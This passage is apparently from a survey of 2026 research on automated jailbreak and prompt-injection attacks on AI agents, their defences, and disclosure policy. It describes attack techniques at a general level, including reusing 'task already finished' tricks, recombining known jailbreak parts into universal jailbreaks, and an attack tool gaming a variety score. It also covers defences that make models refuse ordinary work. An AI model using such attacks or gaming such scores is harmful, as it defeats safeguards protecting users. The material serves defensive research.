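PIPETTE's results are more convincing. Its collection was the largest of the three for both models (8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama), and it gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups, so a large collection evidently isn't harmful in itself. He and colleagues think the number of different strategies in the collection is what matters.

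### Counting strategies instead of attacks

Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on new tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool satisfied one such measure by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. AutoRISE's score also rewards prompts that differ from one another, so it may have a similar weakness.

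PIPETTE tries to measure variety of strategy. A language model reads each successful injection and explains in general terms how it diverts the agent. The system then looks for a small set of recurring strategies that can account for all of these explanations, alone or in combination. When the attack tool writes a new injection, another language model rates how fully the known strategies explain it, on a scale that the system converts to run from 0 to 1. If $E$ is that rating, the tool earns an extra reward of

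$$r = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. A reworded copy of an old trick has an $E$ close to 1 and earns almost nothing. A working injection with $E = 0.3$ earns 0.7. The system updates its list of strategies every so often, so a new trick soon stops paying.

He and colleagues used the same rating to check the other tools' collections for duplicates. They grouped the injections by when the tool found them and measured how well the strategies found up to each point explained a separate set of attacks. If a tool keeps discovering useful strategies, the rating should keep rising. For RL-Hammer it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stopped rising or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE's rating eventually reached about 0.60.

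This supports the idea that many of the injections were duplicates, but it doesn't prove that duplication caused the weaker defence. Nobody has checked the rating against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause. The tools also differed in how many attacks they tried at each step. A cleaner experiment would be to remove the duplicates from PISmith's collection, train on the rest and see whether the defence improves.

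OpenAI ran into the same problem when its attacker faced a single defender, and solved it by adding defenders. A library built from papers might also solve it, since its attacks come from many different people. He et al. didn't try such a library as training data, but literature-mining agents would make that comparison easy.

### Robustness that costs usefulness

An agent that stops working whenever it reads something suspicious is hard to hijack and not much use. He and colleagues therefore also measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed when nobody was attacking it:

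| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Supervised, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| Supervised, PISmith's attacks | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer's attacks | 54.6% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, PISmith's attacks | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Complete PIPETTE system | 64.9% | 41.2% |

Supervised training more than halved the number of tasks the Llama model could complete. In the earlier table, supervised models looked safer than those trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because they did less overall.

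The complete PIPETTE system avoids this loss with a more detailed form of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole task, so a model that obeys the injection and a model that gives up early both get zero. PIPETTE also scores each token the model writes. For token $y$, the score is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y \mid \text{told to obey the injection})}$$

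where both probabilities come from the model itself, with an added instruction that it will not have in real use. A positive score means that the token fits a model which is ignoring the injection and getting on with the job. The system also trains the model to check, before it acts, whether the last thing it read contains instructions and whether its next step serves what the user asked for.

With this training, the two searches hijacked three models on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. The genetic search's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.5% to 10%. But the defence also reduced the share of users' tasks that the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed under attack, from 97.5% to about 89%.

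These searches learn from the target's responses, but He and colleagues gave them no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The searches were therefore not adaptive attacks of the kind Nasr and colleagues used.

### AHA's patches

Training changes the whole model in the hope that it will resist attacks in general. Mao and colleagues tried a narrower defence with AHA, the system that stores an explanation of why each attack works. Each explanation identifies a condition that makes the attack possible, and so indicates what to fix. For example, if an agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of real credentials, the fix is to check authorisation before any privileged action. If an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless steps, the fix is to check their combined effect.

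The team designed one patch for each family of explanations and put them in the software around the model, leaving the model unchanged. On the AgentHazard benchmark, the patches together lowered the attack success rate by 41.11 points, from about 76% to 35%. With the best of three general defences, a version of Meta's Llama Guard that screens incoming messages, the rate was about 49%, 14.44 points higher than with the patches.

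The comparison favours the patches because Mao and colleagues designed them around the same families of weakness that the test attacks exploited, while the general defences were designed without that information. The attacks were also replays of ones written for unpatched agents. An attacker who knew about the patches would look for a way round them, and a third of the attacks succeeded even without being adapted to do so.

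The patches worked less well against attacks that used a fictional story or a faked sign of trust. Those attacks' success rates stayed about 33 percentage points above the average for the other five families, probably because a program can check whether someone has permission to delete a file more easily than it can check whether a story is a pretext.

Mao and colleagues' main results don't include how many ordinary tasks the patched agents could still complete. Tests by He and colleagues show how much this can matter. One detector, PromptGuard, let through only 0.24% of one kind of injection on Qwen3-4B. But it discards the whole of any document it flags, including what the user needs, and the agent completed 16% of its tasks under that attack, compared with 32% with no defence. Authorisation checks could similarly stop a coding agent from doing legitimate work, so the 41-point drop is an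 incomplete result until someone measures this effect.

### Agents that search the literature for fixes

The closest defensive counterpart to agents that read research to build attacks appeared in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents that read about ways to make a model safer, turn the ideas into training programs and test them. The three researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, one at a time, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

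For each failure, four "librarian" agents first survey the published methods. Five research agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each reads the survey and the scores so far, searches the web again, picks a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing its results. A separate model checks that the code matches the paper and doesn't cheat, for example by using test data. The method then gets about 30 minutes to train a small model, and a separate program scores the outcome.

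The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model resists 40% of jailbreaks before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed 45 of the 60 percentage points between the model's starting score and full resistance, or 75% of the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

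For jailbreaks, the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The benchmarks used three kinds of attack: strings of characters added to the request, role play and rewording. A method had to help against all three to score anything, which guards against the narrowness that He and colleagues found in their training data. For jailbreaks, as for each of the other nine failures, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures.

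To keep the model useful, the evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. None of these tests measures whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a weed or a computer process. A jailbreak defence could therefore pass even if it made the model much too cautious about such questions.

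The team compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. For each of those seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. The scoring added to the researchers' disadvantage, because an untested idea that failed to help on one benchmark got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the usefulness check and scored above zero. The comparison is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher cost $150.

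In another experiment, some agents began with a researcher's idea and others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same literature survey, so the experiment doesn't show how much the survey helped.

### Whether defence has a score to optimise

Agents do well when they can measure progress quickly, and attack research offers a convenient measure. The target stays fixed, and an attack either works better than the last one or it doesn't. If $S(a,\theta)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against model $\theta$, the attacker looks for the $a$ that makes it as large as possible. The defender's problem is

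$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in A} \; S(a,\theta) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad U(\theta) \ge U_0$$

where $A$ is the set of all possible attacks, $U$ is the model's usefulness and $U_0$ is the least usefulness that the developer will accept. Nobody can compute the maximum, because $A$ includes attacks that nobody has invented. A real test covers only some of them, so the worst result it finds can't be higher than the true worst case and may be far lower.

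That kind of error does little harm to attack research. If the best attack so far succeeds 80% of the time, the model is at least that vulnerable, and a better attack would only strengthen the conclusion. For a defender, the same error makes the model look safer than it is. Held-out tests help with overfitting to known attacks, but they can't include attacks that don't exist yet.

Usefulness is easier to measure for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the user has a legitimate task, and a benchmark program can check whether the agent finished it and whether it obeyed the attacker. In He and colleagues' work, the basic reward is 1 if the agent finished the task without obeying the attacker and 0 otherwise, so an agent gains nothing by giving up. For jailbreaks, where refusing is correct, the developer has to measure usefulness on a separate set of harmless requests,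 and someone has to decide which requests to include and how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. This may be one reason the most impressive defensive results of 2026 concern prompt injection.

A defence can also do well on a clear measure and then fail to help in practice. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The score ran from 0, where the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reached its full ability. The Decoder reported that the agents' gain on this score vanished in production.

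Chen and colleagues' study has better safeguards against this, including the unseen benchmarks, simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and repeat tests on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. The researchers also had agents work on all ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. But the target models were all open-weight, mostly small and already trained. A company would have to fit the same fixes into the training of a much larger model, alongside everything else the model has to learn.

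## Late 2026: how fast discovery has become, and who gains from the speed

By late 2026, attack agents could do in minutes or hours some of the work that used to take researchers weeks. Agents looking for fixes were also fast, taking 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea in Chen and colleagues' study. The effect on people who use AI products depends more on how soon attackers use a new method and how soon developers repair what they have already released than on the speed of discovery.

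### The measured speeds

The teams behind these systems measured speed in different units:

| System | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Foundry | Minutes to turn one attack paper into a program | 28.2 on average |
| Claudini | Experiments until the agent beat every tuned published method | 6 |
| Claudini | Experiments until the agent found its best method | 82 |
| AutoRISE | Minutes of running attacks in a 30-cycle run | 150 |
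| AutoRedTeamer | Model calls to add eight attacks to the library | 82 (probably incomplete) |
| JailbreakSkill | Most queries to the target for one request | 30 |

Only some of these figures can be converted into hours. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, a Claudini experiment took about 19 minutes. If Opus 4.6 worked at the same pace, it beat the tuned methods in about two hours and found its best method in about 26 hours. There is no common figure for queries per discovery run, partly because Claudini measures its budget in arithmetic operations instead of queries.

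None of these figures measures the time from a paper's publication to a working attack on a deployed product. Jailbreak Foundry's half hour covers the work only up to a program that runs. An attacker would still have to notice the paper, get the program past the current model and the filters around it, and avoid losing the account. Nobody has timed those steps, which could take minutes or months.

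In the closest test on real products, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. The Berkeley non-profit broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that recombines the parts automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models.

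An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and one that worked only for hacking cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, applying expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

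Some of the parts came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes, so for the two weaker models, recombining known attacks is already easy enough for almost anyone.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a paper describing a new attack appears on day 0. Attackers have a working version after $A$ days, and the developer has repaired the product after $R$ days. The product is exposed for

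$$E = \max(0,\; R - A)$$

days. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements:

| Repair time | Exposure if attackers need 30 days | Exposure if attackers need an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 30 days | None | 30 days |
| 7 days | None | 7 days |

With a 45-day repair, faster attackers triple the exposure. The second row is arguably worse, because a developer who took 30 days to make a repair used to be safe without doing anything special. But the harm from attackers' speed is limited. Going from one hour to one minute adds only 59 minutes of exposure, and after that the exposure depends almost entirely on the repair time.

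Developers can use the same tools to shorten $R$. Someone has to reproduce an attack before testing a fix for it, and Fang and colleagues estimate that reproducing one by hand took weeks or months. If that step accounts for 21 of the 45 days, automating it cuts the repair to 24 days. Exposure is then 24 days, still more than the original 15, because the attackers saved 30 days and the developer saved 21. Exposure falls below its original level only if developers save more time than attackers do.

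The model assumes that the published attack works on the product, but attacks that succeed on some current AI models mostly fail on others. It also assumes that the repair is complete and that nobody used the attack before the paper came out. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so $R$ is effectively infinite for those copies. Open-weight models are also the ones that white-box attacks like Claudini's can target directly.

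### How long repairs take

Dated records of jailbreak repairs are rare. The most detailed one concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found that they could prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put the model under export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

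Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. These dates suggest the repair took about 18 days, but Anthropic may have seen the report before the order, and the classifier may have been ready well before the talks with the government ended.

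Nobody could attack Fable 5 during the 18 days it was offline, so they don't count as exposure either. Withdrawing a product ends its exposure immediately but also cuts off every legitimate user. The repair also had a lasting drawback, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

A classifier aimed at one technique is a narrow fix. Making a model resist a whole class of attacks usually means changing its training, and users get the benefit when the next model comes out. OpenAI reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. That is fast progress, but the model still failed sometimes, and four months is a long time in the exposure model. When OpenAI announced the results in July, it was still testing new safeguards for the office vending machine that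 GPT-Red had tricked.

Repairs can also be hard to check. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI responded with several updates, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how effective the final version was, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

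Repairs to the weaker models on FAR.AI's leaderboard are delayed for a different reason. Every weakness the toolkit found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Repair time for the weaker models therefore depends mostly on how long a company takes to decide to adopt those defences, and faster research will not shorten that.

### Whether defences are getting harder to break

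UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to find. The time experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

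In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. That fits FAR.AI's results, in which the cost of breaking leading models released within months of one another differed more than a hundredfold. Davies also stresses that robustness varies by type of harm, so the 40-fold increase for biology is weak evidence about other areas.

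The most recent figure in hours is for hacking, where UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop. This figure can't be combined with the biology figures to show a trend, but it shows that several hours of expert work could still defeat a leading model in 2026. Expert hours are also becoming harder to compare across years. UK AISI has an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, so an expert hour in 2026 may include far more computer searching than one in 2024.

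OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6* system card, a safety report published with the model, that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is more than 50 times FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000.

According to the security firm Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in the same system card that the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

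FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks, and the institute may have had more access. Still, they suggest that automatically recombining well-known techniques misses attacks that skilled testers find in an afternoon.

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show further progress. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three tests:

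| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking jailbreaks that get past the model | 41% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's automated indirect prompt injections that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Prompt injections from Gray Swan's contests that succeed within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and the other two from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The failure rate fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own prompt injection tests and about threefold on the outside set. This is partly because counting an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works makes a small failure rate look larger. It is probably also because OpenAI trained Astra against attackers like those in its own tests.

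The first row may also make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI says its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. If the hacking tests work the same way, GPT-5.6 Sol faced attacks selected partly because they worked on models like it. To check that the improvement carries over to other attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had not used in training.

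Those fixed tests also let a defender keep using published and discovered attacks after they stop working, while an attacker gets no comparable benefit from them. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier testing on each new model, so a weakness it has repaired is less likely to return unnoticed.

### What people still contribute

GPT-Red beat human contestants by a wide margin on scenarios from an earlier Gray Swan contest, but Gray Swan still pays people to attack models. In October 2026 it launched its largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack AI agents with prompt injections.

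Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the rules require a human to drive each AI agent. Anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from the current contest and future ones. Because people and agents work together, the contest can't show what an agent would achieve alone.

The work has become harder. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes, and clever ones could usually break any company's model within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking today's agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years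 of experience. (Gray Swan sells testing to AI companies and needs recruits, so it has an interest in saying both that the work is hard and that newcomers can learn it.)

As skilled people become scarcer, automation becomes more valuable to both attackers and developers. It probably matters more to amateur attackers, who usually can't hire experts as developers can. People who couldn't have implemented a paper's methods themselves gain the most from an agent that mines the literature.

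### Malicious use

It is unknown whether anyone has used a literature-mining agent to attack an AI product with criminal intent. The warnings about these systems concern possible misuse and are not evidence of an attack. *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes GPT-Red as capable of causing harm if misused. Fang and colleagues similarly write that their system may lower the barrier to misuse.

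A real case of misuse would be hard to recognise. A developer who finds a jailbreak in its logs can see the prompt, but not whether the sender wrote it, copied it from a forum or got it from an agent that had read a paper. The number of confirmed cases could therefore stay at zero for some time after misuse had begun. Reports of criminals using AI to break into ordinary computer systems don't show whether this misuse has begun, because the targets in those cases aren't AI systems.

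### Who should get the attacks and the code

The three best-known teams made different choices about release. Fang and colleagues published Jailbreak Foundry's code, arguing that it makes safety tests more reproducible and up to date and supports authorised red teaming. They call the system dual use and favour responsible release practices, but don't specify what those should be.

Panfilov and colleagues released every attack that Claudini's agents discovered, along with the code for evaluating them. They want agents like theirs to become the minimum test for any new defence, and the release makes that test much easier for other researchers to apply. They leave open whether automation will favour attackers or defenders overall.

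OpenAI did not release GPT-Red, so that malicious users couldn't get the skills it had trained into the model. It did publish the training method, and its announcement includes a sample attack. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI published the results, a classification of jailbreaks, and excerpts from some that worked, but withheld some attacks.

Withholding an attack's code protects less than it used to. Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt some attacks from the text of the papers alone, and they lost little of their strength on average. For simple attacks, withholding the code may delay attackers by less than an hour. It still helps with complicated ones, since the success rate of one attack fell by half without the original code. But these results come from models of early 2026 or before, and better models will probably fill in more of the missing details.

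Delaying the paper is more effective. If the researchers tell the developer about the attack $N$ days before they publish, exposure becomes

$$E = \max(0,\; R - N - A)$$

If a repair takes 45 days and attackers need only an hour to build the attack, systems are exposed for about 45 days. Private notice 30 days before publication cuts that to 15 days, the same exposure as when attackers needed a month. Private notice can therefore replace the protection that slow attackers used to provide. Withholding code only increases the time attackers need ($A$), and for simple attacks it no longer adds much.

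This argument for notice has limits. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a leak becomes more likely as researchers tell more companies. Some developers may never repair the flaw, as the leaderboard suggests, so the notice period needs a fixed end. Other people may find the attack before the period ends. Another group independently discovered GPT-Red's trick of imitating the target's reasoning, and two of Claudini's agents arrived at the same algorithm.

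Researchers also need to trust that a report will get a sensible response. The Fable 5 episode gave them reason to doubt this. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. If a minor finding can take a product off the market, companies have a reason to discourage outsiders from looking for flaws.

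Anthropic is now drafting a common scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little human effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easy the technique is to obtain.

Literature-mining agents affect the last two. A technique that needs specialist knowledge scores low for ease of access, but an agent that can read the paper supplies much of that knowledge. A published attack could therefore become more severe without changing, and a score from 2025 may already be too low. Anthropic expects to revise the framework as partners respond, and has opened a programme for researchers to privately submit hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5.

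There is a good case for releasing tools that reproduce old attacks, because the attacks are already public and accurate programs give defenders better tests. But when a new attack works on a product people are using, a fixed period of private notice seems worth the delay.

GPT-Red fits neither case, because it can keep producing new attacks. OpenAI had good reason to withhold it, but other developers would benefit if the company ran it against their models on request. The advantage of withholding it will also shrink as ordinary models improve. GPT-5.5 already did about as well as GPT-Red on easy data-theft tasks.

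Submissions to the preprint server arXiv have risen for years. That growth covers every field, and a new paper on attacks doesn't always contain a useful new method. But people can't keep up with all the new papers themselves, which favours whoever automates the reading.

More methods also mean more combinations. Claudini's 33 published attacks make 528 possible pairs, and 66 would make 2,145. Researchers can notify developers only of attacks they have found, so developers have to search for untried combinations themselves. An attacker with the same library can start searching on the same day.
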